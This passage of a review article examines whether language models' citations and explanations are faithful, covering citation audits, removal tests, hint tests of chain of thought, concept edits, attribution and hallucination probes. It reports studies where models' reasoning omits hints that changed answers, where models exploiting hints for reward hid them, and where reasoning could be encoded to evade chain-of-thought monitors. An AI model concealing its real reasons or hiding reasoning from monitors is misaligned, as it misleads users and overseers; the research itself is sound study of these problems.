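| Xu and colleagues | A single claim | The cited pages contradict it or don't address it | 11.0% |
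| Oumi, in The Decoder | A correct answer | The linked pages don't let a reader verify it | 56% |

The unit matters most for the two audits of AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues' figures imply about 13 claims per summary. If every summary had 13 claims, and each claim independently had an 11 percent chance of being unsupported, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim would be:

1 − 0.89<sup>13</sup> ≈ 0.78

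Errors probably cluster in some summaries, which would lower the share of summaries with at least one error. Oumi reports that about half of the Overviews it checked contained facts that the cited sources didn't support. That could be consistent with one unsupported claim in nine, though the audits also used different searches and graders.

Definitions of failure also vary. The EBU's sourcing category combines invented links, missing links and links to pages that don't support the claim. Xu and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, which found that the share "not fully supported" was between 50 and 90 percent. By that standard, a statement with one unsupported detail can count as a failure, as can a complete invention.

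The figures are more useful for comparisons within one audit. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 percent in its earlier test to 37 percent in the EBU study. Anyone choosing a system should run all the candidates on the same questions and report existence, support and coverage separately, because an invented link, an irrelevant page and a missing citation need different fixes.

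### Citations attached after the fact

None of these audits tested whether the model relied on the documents it cited. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the model relied on it, meaning that the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Some systems can't cite the pages their answer came from, because they write the answer first and search for supporting pages afterwards. A system that reads the documents before answering can also fail, if the model answers from stored knowledge and then looks for a document containing the same words. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. If asked for the capital of Germany, such a model might cite a page that states the answer, or one that only mentions Berlin's nightlife.

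To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer with citations. They used questions that people had typed into Google and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question and attached citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage, where it had no context.
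3. They gave the model the question again, with the altered passage among the others.
4. They checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

A bare phrase added to the end of a passage about something else doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites the passage for it is probably matching words. The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for other information.

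The 57 percent figure is the rate at which one model, on one set of questions, cited passages that the researchers had altered to mislead it. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalised. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) extends it to current retrieval systems in general. The rate for random passages was much lower, which suggests that the model considered the topic of a passage as well as matching words.

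The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from stored knowledge. The passage the model had first cited was still in the input, so it may have read the answer there and cited the altered passage as well. The results are good evidence that Command R+ often chose its citations by a shallow match, but weaker evidence about where its answers came from. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the model's internal process stays the same when they add irrelevant text, and that nobody has checked this.

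### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1 8B for the decision to cite. They asked simple questions, such as the name of Uganda's capital, and ran each one twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a document that contained an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form. They prompted the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

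They then copied internal activity from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of the preference in one condition. If the strength were 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score would be 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, meaning that the copied activity had restored half of the difference.

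Several parts of the model apparently have to work together before it cites. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60 percent of the effect, but restoring any one head recovered only 10 to 30 percent. The process began with a match between names. When "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, an early layer marked the word, and later layers used the mark. Changing the activity at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

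Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether the model cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, a correct answer with a correct citation would not show that the answer came from the document. However, the irrelevant documents in their experiment were randomly chosen facts, usually about something else, so the model could tell the two conditions apart just by matching the name "Uganda". A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital.

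The researchers could also change how often the model cited sources. Amplifying the relevant parts of the model by 20 percent restored over 90 percent of missing citations, and weakening those parts removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, the same amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right set from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. The parts evidently affect citing outside the original test, but the model still rarely chose exactly the right set of sources.

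### The removal test

A more direct way to test reliance is to delete the cited document and see whether the claim disappears. Guo gives the score as:

reliance score = *p*(claim with the document) − *p*(claim without the document)

The tester keeps the question and the other documents the same and runs the model many times with the cited document and many times without it. Answers that express the claim in different words should count as the same. Suppose a model gives the figure of 8,000 vehicles in 90 percent of runs with the memo and 85 percent without it. The score is 0.90 − 0.85, or 0.05, so the memo made little difference. If the figure appeared in only 10 percent of runs without the memo, the score would be 0.80, and the claim would depend heavily on the memo.

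It takes many runs to distinguish a small score from zero. With 100 runs in each condition, the margin of error for the score of 0.05 is about 0.09 either way, so the true effect could be zero. The score of 0.80 has a similar margin but is clearly above zero. A developer who can read the token probabilities can calculate the probability of a fixed answer without repeated runs, as the CTRL-RAG training reward does.

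A low score shows that the model didn't need the document, but it may still have used it. The model might read the figure from the memo when the memo is available and recall it from its weights otherwise. To check whether the model used the memo, the tester can change the memo's figure to 9,500. If the answer changes to 9,500, the model was reading the memo. If it stays at 8,000, another source of information determined the answer, although the conflict itself may have changed the model's behaviour, as it did in FAITHCONFLICT.

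Duplicate documents cause a different problem. Suppose the county's website repeats the memo's traffic figure, and the system retrieves both pages.

| Documents in the input | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| Memo and website | 0.90 |
| Memo only | 0.88 |
| Website only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing both pages gives a score of 0.80, but removing either one alone gives 0.02, which makes it look as if neither matters. The tester should therefore group documents that contain the same information and remove each group as a whole.

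The tester can divide the credit between them by averaging each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. This average is called the Shapley value. Adding the memo first raises the probability by 0.78, and adding it second raises it by 0.02, so its average contribution is 0.40. The website also gets 0.40, and the two add up to the full 0.80. This method takes a lot of computation when there are many documents, since ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations.

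The opposite problem arises when a claim needs two documents. If one page has George Harrison's birth date and another has his album's release date, removing either might lower the probability that the model correctly states his age at the release from 0.90 to 0.10. Each page would score 0.80, and adding the scores would count the same effect twice.

### When reliance matters

When a reader checks a single claim, it is enough that the cited source supports it. Someone who wants to know how many vehicles cross Mill Bridge can find the figure in the memo, and it makes no difference to them whether the model read the memo or remembered the number. People often recall a fact and look up a reference afterwards, which is acceptable if the reference is sound.

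Wallat and colleagues argue that a model's reliance on the source it cites matters in fields such as law and medicine, where it can be hard to judge whether the source supports the claim. But evidence of reliance can't replace checking for that support, because a model can rely heavily on a document and still misread it. Such evidence is more useful to people who maintain a system or pay for its sources.

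Suppose a team is debugging an assistant that gives drivers the wrong weight limit for a bridge and cites a maintenance manual. If the limit actually came from an old press release in the same collection, correcting the manual won't fix the error. The team would find the press release by removing documents one at a time, and in groups where they repeat one another, and checking whether the answer changes.

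Perplexity has a programme that shares revenue with publishers. If a company paid publishers for each citation, it could pay one publisher for a claim that the model had taken from another's page. Credit is harder to assign when an article has been republished. In the Tow Center test, Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles for three of ten excerpts, despite the company's partnership with that publisher. If the original and a copy are both in the input, a removal test on either one could give a score near zero, so a payment rule would need a way to assign credit for identical text.

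Knowing whether a system relies on a document also helps predict what it will do when the document changes. If the engineer updates the traffic figure to 9,500, a system that takes the figure from the memo should update its answer, but one that recalls it may keep producing 8,000 and linking to a page that no longer supports it. An audit of citation support before the update would have given both systems a perfect score. Anyone who maintains documents that change, such as price lists or drug dosing guides, should test for this by altering a few entries and asking again.

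### Explanations that a reader can trace to a source

A long explanation is harder to cite than a single fact, because the model adds definitions, background and examples that the user didn't ask for. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measured how much of such an explanation closely matches a textbook. They gave six older models 90 popular programming questions from Stack Overflow, along with passages from a textbook on the relevant language. The prompt required a page reference for every statement.

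Each explanation was split into clauses, and a clause counted as traceable if its embedding was similar enough to that of a clause in the textbook. The median share of traceable clauses ranged from 22 percent for GPT-4o to 40 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the models weren't given the textbook passages, the median was zero, although they still answered the questions correctly. Much of the untraceable material came from the models' stored knowledge. For example, in an answer about reading files in the programming language Pharo, GPT-4o recommended a tool that the textbook never mentions.

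Sovrano and Bacchelli attribute part of the problem to retrieval. A system usually retrieves passages only for the user's question, so the model has none for the background it adds. Their method, chain-of-illocution prompting, also searches for questions the explanation must answer along the way. For "What is dependency injection?", these include what a dependency is and what the dependency inversion principle says. The median traceable share rose from 33.3 to 54.5 percent for Llama-3 8B, but GPT-4o's improvement was too small to rule out chance. In a study with 165 participants, the method did not significantly reduce satisfaction with the explanations.

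These percentages measure how closely the model's text resembles the book, which is a rough substitute for checking whether the citations support it. Passages with similar embeddings can differ in meaning, and a correct example that the model came up with itself will lower the score. The test also compares clauses with the whole textbook, so it doesn't establish that the cited page is the right one. Nor does it show that the model relied on the book, since the model may have learned the same explanation in training.

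Keeping strictly to the retrieved text can lead to wrong answers when the search misses a relevant passage. The Pharo textbook mentions an operator called *yourself* only briefly, and the search missed that passage. The smaller models, which followed the retrieved text more closely, produced answers wrongly stating that the operator doesn't exist. The larger models usually avoided the mistake by drawing on stored knowledge, but a reader could not have traced that part of the answer to the retrieved passages.

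## Asking a model to explain its answer

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model for its reasons or read its chain of thought. An explanation is convincing if its reasons would justify the answer, but explanation faithfulness requires those reasons to match what produced the answer.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man with a compassionate personality and a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills. Over 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85 percent of cases, age in 62 percent and gender in none. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 preferred the older applicant, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The explanations still never mentioned gender, though any one of them would have looked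 reasonable to an employer.

Someone checking a summary can read its source, but someone checking a model's explanation has no comparable record of the model's reasons. The model computes each answer using billions of numbers, and nobody can write out the correct explanation for comparison. Human ratings don't solve this, because people can only judge whether the reasons sound right. For example, a model might add two numbers by an unusual internal method and then describe carrying digits as taught in school, and most readers would accept that explanation.

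Researchers can edit a model so that they know, in some cases, which of its explanations are faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited models to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, to compare tests of faithfulness. For unedited models, researchers usually change the question or add to it and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

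### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features planted in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Later hint tests mostly follow the same steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option.
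4. Check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint.

The result is an admission rate:

admission rate = changed answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint ÷ all changed answers

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test on reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found admission rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and several kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints in the table changed 10,276 answers, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought had depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent the remaining cases to three other LLM judges.

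| Hint | Admission rate, Claude as judge (%) | Admission rate, word search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

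The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. The word search accepted any chain of thought that mentioned the professor's view, while Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on it. A model can mention the professor, then give an argument that looks independent and reach the professor's answer.

The rates for individual models depend just as much on the classifier. With Claude as judge, they ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by that method, at 68.3 percent, and first by the other method, at 98.9 percent. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent for the same 10,276 cases, depending on the classifier. Young compared the classifiers with one another instead of with human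 labels, so the study doesn't establish which is most accurate.

DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates from different studies are of little use for comparing models.

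Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 percent. Young concludes that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. That seems too strong, because the prompt asked the model to select an answer, not to explain it, so a short reply could leave out the hint simply because it gave no reasons at all. Still, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not find out about the hint.

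Models often omit the hint even when asked to explain their answers. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the reasons behind 50 changed answers per type of hint. When the hint was an answer hidden in metadata, neither model's explanations ever acknowledged it, according to an LLM judge. When it was a professor's opinion, the models acknowledged it in 54 and 68 percent of cases, respectively.

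Some answers might have changed without the hint, since unrelated text in a prompt can also sway an uncertain model. If unrelated text would have moved 3 percent of answers to the hinted option, then in about one in eleven of Young's changed answers, the model would have had no influence from the hint to report. The admission rate also excludes cases where the hint made no difference, so a model that credited every hint it saw would score 100 percent even though many of its explanations would be false.

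### Changing a concept in the question

Matton and colleagues measure how much the facts already in a question influence the model's answer, rather than planting a hint, which tests one artificial cause. They compare each fact's influence with how often the model's explanations cite it.

Suppose a bank asks a model 100 times whether to approve a loan, and the model approves it 40 times. The bank then changes one fact in the application at a time and runs each new version 100 times.

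| Change | Approved after the change | Measured effect | Explanations that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income raised by a fifth | 50% | 0.02 | 90% |
| Missed payment removed | 60% | 0.08 | 80% |
| Postcode moved to a richer district | 80% | 0.33 | 0% |
| Purpose changed from a car to a kitchen | 40% | 0.00 | 10% |

The measured effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If *p* is the original probability of an answer and *q* its probability after the change, then:

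effect = sum over the answers of *q* × log(*q* ÷ *p*)

For the postcode, this is 0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. If the bank tries several new values for a fact, it averages their effects.

The score for explanation faithfulness is the correlation between the last two columns. It is 1 if the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects and negative if they tend to cite the facts that matter least. Here it is −0.52. If the explanations had cited the postcode 95 percent of the time, the score would have risen only to 0.55, because they still would have cited income 90 percent of the time despite its small effect.

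The correlation does not reflect how often the explanations cite anything. If they cited the postcode 4 percent of the time, the missed payment 1 percent of the time and the other facts never, the correlation would be close to 1, even though nearly all the explanations would omit the main cause. The bank should therefore read the table as well as the correlation.

It also needs enough runs. With 100 runs per version, the 10-point change for income has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true effect could be zero. Matton and colleagues used 50 runs per version and reduced the uncertainty by assuming, in their statistical model, that similar facts have effects of similar size across a set of questions.

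The three models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 0.75 (GPT-3.5), 0.62 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.56 (GPT-4o) on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. The ranking is uncertain because the 90 percent intervals overlap widely (GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00). On 30 medical exam questions, the models scored lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, then asked which was generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the models avoid judgements about social groups. The original answer was sensible,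 but the stated reason was at best incomplete. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect on its answers.

In one medical question, a 19-year-old had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, at 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor who checked only the evidence cited in these explanations would have missed the evidence that most affected the choice.

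If removing a fact has little effect on a model's answer, the model may still have used that fact. When vital signs and weight both point to the same treatment, removing only one may not change the answer, just as removing one of two duplicate documents can hide a model's reliance on both. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are related in this way. They also used GPT-4o to write the altered questions, and it sometimes made mistakes.

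### Contradicting the explanation

In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test an explanation by contradicting it. A model writes a statement that means the opposite of the explanation, adds it to the question and asks the target model again. If the answer changes, the explanation counts as faithful. In an example from an earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), a model says no when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, because similar poles repel. When told that similar poles attract, it changes its answer to yes.

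The score is the drop in support for the original answer:

score = *p*(original answer) − *p*(original answer, given the contradiction)

If a model changes its answer when the prompt contradicts its explanation, this shows that the answer depends on the stated reason once the prompt mentions it, but not that the same reason produced the original answer. Suppose GPT-3.5 says it chose one nurse over another for better problem-solving skills, then switches when told that the other applicant solves problems better. The explanation passes the test even if gender decided the original answer.

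A true explanation can also fail this test. A model that reliably answers questions about magnetism might reject the false statement that similar poles attract and keep its answer. The models in FAITHCONFLICT often rejected false claims this way, so the test partly measures how readily a model accepts a false premise.

Chuang and colleagues offer a theoretical analysis in support of the score, but they define an explanation's faithfulness as a change in the answer when the explanation's content is contradicted. Showing that the stated reasons produced the original answer would take further evidence. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained answers from two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. They saw only the questions and answers, not what happened inside those models, so a high score may mostly reflect how well an explanation argues for the answer.

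### Attempts to improve explanations

*FaithLM* also uses the score to rewrite explanations. The explaining model sees its earlier attempts with their scores and tries to do better, for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a contradiction changes the answer. Scores rose on all three sets of questions in the 2024 version, but repeated attempts would raise them even without better explanations. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of passing for an irrelevant reason, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts would be:

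1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88

The rewritten explanations were also closer to ones written by people. This is evidence that they were more convincing, but the nursing example shows that being convincing is different from being faithful.

Alon and colleagues use information from inside the model. They first apply an attribution method, which traces the answer back through the network and gives every token in the question a relevance score from 0 to 1. While the model writes its explanation, they add a fraction of these scores to its attention in three middle layers:

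new attention = old attention + *α* × relevance

The method steers the explanation towards the parts of the question that contributed most to the answer. If *α* is too large, the model starts repeating itself, so *α* is set to the largest value that keeps the text fluent. The method needs no training but needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

The table gives admission rates for Llama-3.1 8B, as judged by an LLM, over 1,000 changed answers per type of hint. The open prompt asks "What were the reasons behind your choice?" The direct prompt asks for the true reason and tells the model to separately list any hint from outside the question.

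| Hint | Open prompt | Open prompt, steered | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 8.6 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Metadata | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Professor's opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Code for the grader | 2.8 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |

Steering helped in every row, but most explanations still omitted the hint under the open prompt. For three of the four hints, the direct prompt alone helped more than steering. The direct prompt is worth trying but isn't dependable. It lowered the rate for two of the hints with Qwen 2.5 7B, and with GPT-4o it lowered the rate for a professor's opinion from 54 to 42 percent.

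Llama's responses also depended on the stated source of the hint. When Alon and colleagues attributed it to a Stanford professor, Llama changed about 75 percent of its answers, and 21.2 percent of its explanations mentioned the professor. When they attributed it to a taxi driver, Llama changed about 38 percent of its answers, and only 2.3 percent of its explanations mentioned the driver. Steering raised the share of explanations that mentioned the source to 43.8 percent for the professor and 13.0 percent for the driver.

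All these figures come from cases where the hint had changed the answer, so they can't show whether steering or direct questioning also produces false admissions. A fair test would also include cases where the model saw a hint and kept its original answer. A good method should raise admissions only in cases where the hint changed the answer.

Training models to give more consistent explanations could create a similar problem. Zhao and Daumé measured whether explanations support the answers they accompany and found that more than 62 percent did not do so consistently. Direct preference optimisation improved consistency. However, a skilful rationalisation can support its answer perfectly, so training for consistency could remove the contradictions that make some false explanations easy to spot.

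Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn against training models to mention planted hints. A model could learn to mention any professor or answer key in its prompt without changing how it explains ordinary decisions. They note that one recent attempt at such training used test cases that closely matched the training data. Developers who train on hints should therefore test the model with concept edits on questions that contain no hint.

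### The dispute over chain of thought

Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. Researchers disagree about how much the chain reveals of how the model reached its answer.

Critics point to the hint tests. If a hint changes the answer but the reasoning text never mentions it, a reader gets a false picture of why the model answered as it did. Young also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models that had learned to exploit hints for reward during training mentioned the hints in their chains of thought less than 2 percent of the time. Writing out reasoning can also make a model less faithful to its source, as it did with Llama-3.1 70B's summaries in FAITHCONFLICT.

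Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint test treats an incomplete account as a false one. No short text can list everything that influenced a calculation spread across a whole network. They reproduced the critics' result on three small models, where at least 80 percent of the relevant chains of thought failed to mention the hint. In one of their other tests on those same chains of thought, they replaced the whole text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent for one combination of model and hint. The text had therefore contributed to some answers even though it omitted the hint.

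They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the reasoning text. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and the reasoning written for it. If adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.30. If the original question, paired with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint, gives 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. For the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions.

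This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. But we would also expect it if the hint led the model to write a one-sided argument, which then pushed it towards the hinted answer. The argument would then be part of the cause, but a reader still could not tell that the professor's opinion had shaped it.

A third experiment gives weaker support. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. For Gemma-3 4B and the professor hint, this chance came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16. They take this as a sign that the model leaves the hint out for lack of space. However, an independent 13 percent chance per sample would give almost the same figure (1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.89), and most users read only one sample. For the other two hints, the small models' rates barely rose with more samples.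 Zaman and Srivastava argue that if models mentioned hints at random, the rates would have risen similarly for every hint, but a per-sample rate near zero would stay near zero over 16 samples.

Chain of thought is easier to defend for tasks that a model can't do without it. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with too many successive steps has to run through the text the model writes. If the calculation needs a running total of bridge tolls, for example, the total has to appear in that text in some form. A tester can change the total and see whether the final answer changes with it. A model can favour a professor's answer or a female nurse without any such steps, so the hint test is an especially hard case for chain of thought.

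This matters to people who monitor models for dangerous behaviour. A plan with many difficult steps is more likely to leave traces in the text than a simple bias. According to Zaman and Srivastava, Korbak and colleagues value chain of thought for such monitoring but want additional checks, because the text can be unfaithful. Young reports that Baker and colleagues argue that even unfaithful text can be informative for monitoring, as long as it correlates with the behaviour a monitor cares about. Even this weaker requirement can fail, because models can encode reasoning in text that people can't interpret, according to earlier research cited by Young.

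The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A chain of thought can influence the answer and still omit what a reader most needs to know. The critics are right that a cause it leaves out may have affected the answer, but as the defenders point out, that omission doesn't make the rest of the text useless.

### What a user can infer

Suppose a hint changes 100 of a model's 300 answers, and the model mentions the hint only when it changed the answer. If the model mentions it in 25 of those 100 cases, 275 explanations don't mention it, and the hint changed 75 of those answers, or 27 percent. The user would have estimated 33 percent before reading the explanation, so the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the hint had no effect. If the model mentioned the hint in 70 of the 100 cases, the figure would fall to 13 percent, and the lack of a mention would be useful evidence.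 But users rarely know how often their model acknowledges the kind of influence that concerns them.

A user can still judge whether the stated reasons are good. Suppose a model reads the Mill Bridge memo and recommends closing the bridge because nobody has inspected the base of the pier. The engineer can check that the memo reports this and decide whether it justifies a closure. The engineer can make this one decision without knowing whether the missing inspection led the model to its recommendation.

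Whether a model's explanation gives its real reason matters if a road agency wants to use the model on 500 bridges. Suppose the model recommends closing almost any bridge built before 1940 because of its age, but cites some other plausible reason each time. An engineer might accept every explanation, but the agency would close sound old bridges and overlook dangerous new ones.

The agency can treat each explanation as a prediction. If the missing inspection is the reason, adding a sentence that says divers found the base sound should make the model less likely to recommend closure. Changing only the opening date should make little difference. The agency can run the original and edited versions of a sample of reports several times each, and it should also vary facts that the explanations never mention. A bank can test postcodes this way, and an employer can test gender, because asking the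 model whether these mattered would only produce another self-explanation.

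## Looking for the reasons inside the model

Changing the facts in a question shows which of them affect the answer, but not how the model uses them to reach it. People who can run calculations on the model itself can investigate that too. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, distinguish local explainability, which explains one output, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. Neither has to rely on the model's own explanation of its answer.

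### Scoring the words in the input

Input attribution scores each word in a prompt by how much it changed the output. The tester chooses an output to explain, such as the probability that the model recommends closing a bridge, and a baseline for comparison, such as the prompt without the words in question. There are several ways to calculate the scores.

The simplest way to measure a word's influence is to remove it and run the model again. Using gradients takes less computation. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. One calculation covers every word, but it describes only tiny changes, which don't usually turn one word into another. Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. SHAP, another common method, uses Shapley values,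 which average each item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added. Shapley values can also divide credit between documents.

Suppose an inspection report describes a pier as "not safe", and a model reads versions of the report with one or both words removed.

| Words present | Probability of recommending closure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| "safe" | 0.10 |
| "not" | 0.30 |
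| "not safe" | 0.90 |

Adding "not" first changes nothing, while adding it after "safe" raises the probability by 0.80. Adding "safe" first lowers the probability by 0.20, while adding it after "not" raises it by 0.60. The Shapley values are the averages:

"not": (0 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.40

"safe": (−0.20 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.20

The Shapley values add up to 0.60, the full difference between 0.30 and 0.90. Removing each word from the complete phrase would instead give scores of 0.80 and 0.60, which together count the effect of the combination twice. But the Shapley value of 0.20 for "safe" averages opposite effects in different contexts, so someone who saw only that score might conclude that calling a pier safe makes the model more likely to recommend closure.

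### When attribution is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of mistake can't be avoided by interpreting the scores more cleverly. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

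sum of scores = *f*(input) − average *f*(baseline)

A method is linear if, whenever the features don't interact, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

A model with one feature shows the source of the problem. Suppose a bank's model uses only income to set the probability of approving a loan. The probability is 0.20 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 0.50 for an applicant who earns £40,000, so completeness requires income to have a score of 0.30. The applicant can't tell from this score whether earning slightly more would help, because the score would be the same whether the probability keeps rising above £40,000 or peaks at £38,000 and is already falling at £40,000.

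Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because each feature that doesn't interact with the others behaves like the single feature in the example. A flexible enough model can behave in any way near the applicant's income and compensate elsewhere. A rule for reading the scores might be right for some models, but Bilodeau and colleagues judge it by its worst case. If a coin toss decides between "more income helps" and "more income hurts", the rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model add up to 1. No rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

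The theorem applies to model classes that can bend in this way, including ordinary neural networks but not simple linear models, when the baseline includes values away from the input. The scores still divide up the difference from the baseline, but people often use them for more than that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results. A score of zero doesn't support that conclusion in general.

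Experiments on eight standard datasets also found failures on average, so the problem isn't confined to contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model many times on inputs that differ in the relevant way, as the bank's test of postcodes did. The equivalent test for a word in a prompt is to replace it with the alternatives that matter and count how often the answer changes.

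### Probes that flag errors during writing

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To build one that flags unsupported claims, a developer can follow these steps:

1. Have the model write many answers, and label the names, dates and other details in them as supported or unsupported.
2. Record the model's internal numbers at each labelled token.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from those numbers.
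4. Run the classifier on each token of a new answer as the model writes it, and flag scores above a cutoff.

A linear probe multiplies each internal number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose there were only two internal numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.82. Real probes do the same with thousands of numbers.

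Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, report that on long answers to factual and medical questions, such probes far outperformed checks based on the model's uncertainty. The method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Training a small set of extra weights inside the model along with the probe improved the results further. Running a probe also takes little compute, since it needs only one weighted sum per token and no extra answers from the model.

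The probes were trained only on invented entities, but they also transferred to short trivia questions and to wrong answers in mathematics. They must therefore detect something more general than particular names, perhaps a sign that the model is guessing. If so, they would be more useful for checking factuality than faithfulness. A model that summarises the Mill Bridge memo and writes 1934 because that date is strongly encoded in its weights may show no sign of guessing.

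Detecting departures from a source requires training on examples of them. The internal scores that Sun and colleagues tested on such examples had some success but missed many errors. Probes can also use other parts of the model, and *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) combines activity from every layer. It also cites earlier work that linked departures from the input to models attending to their own generated text instead of the source.

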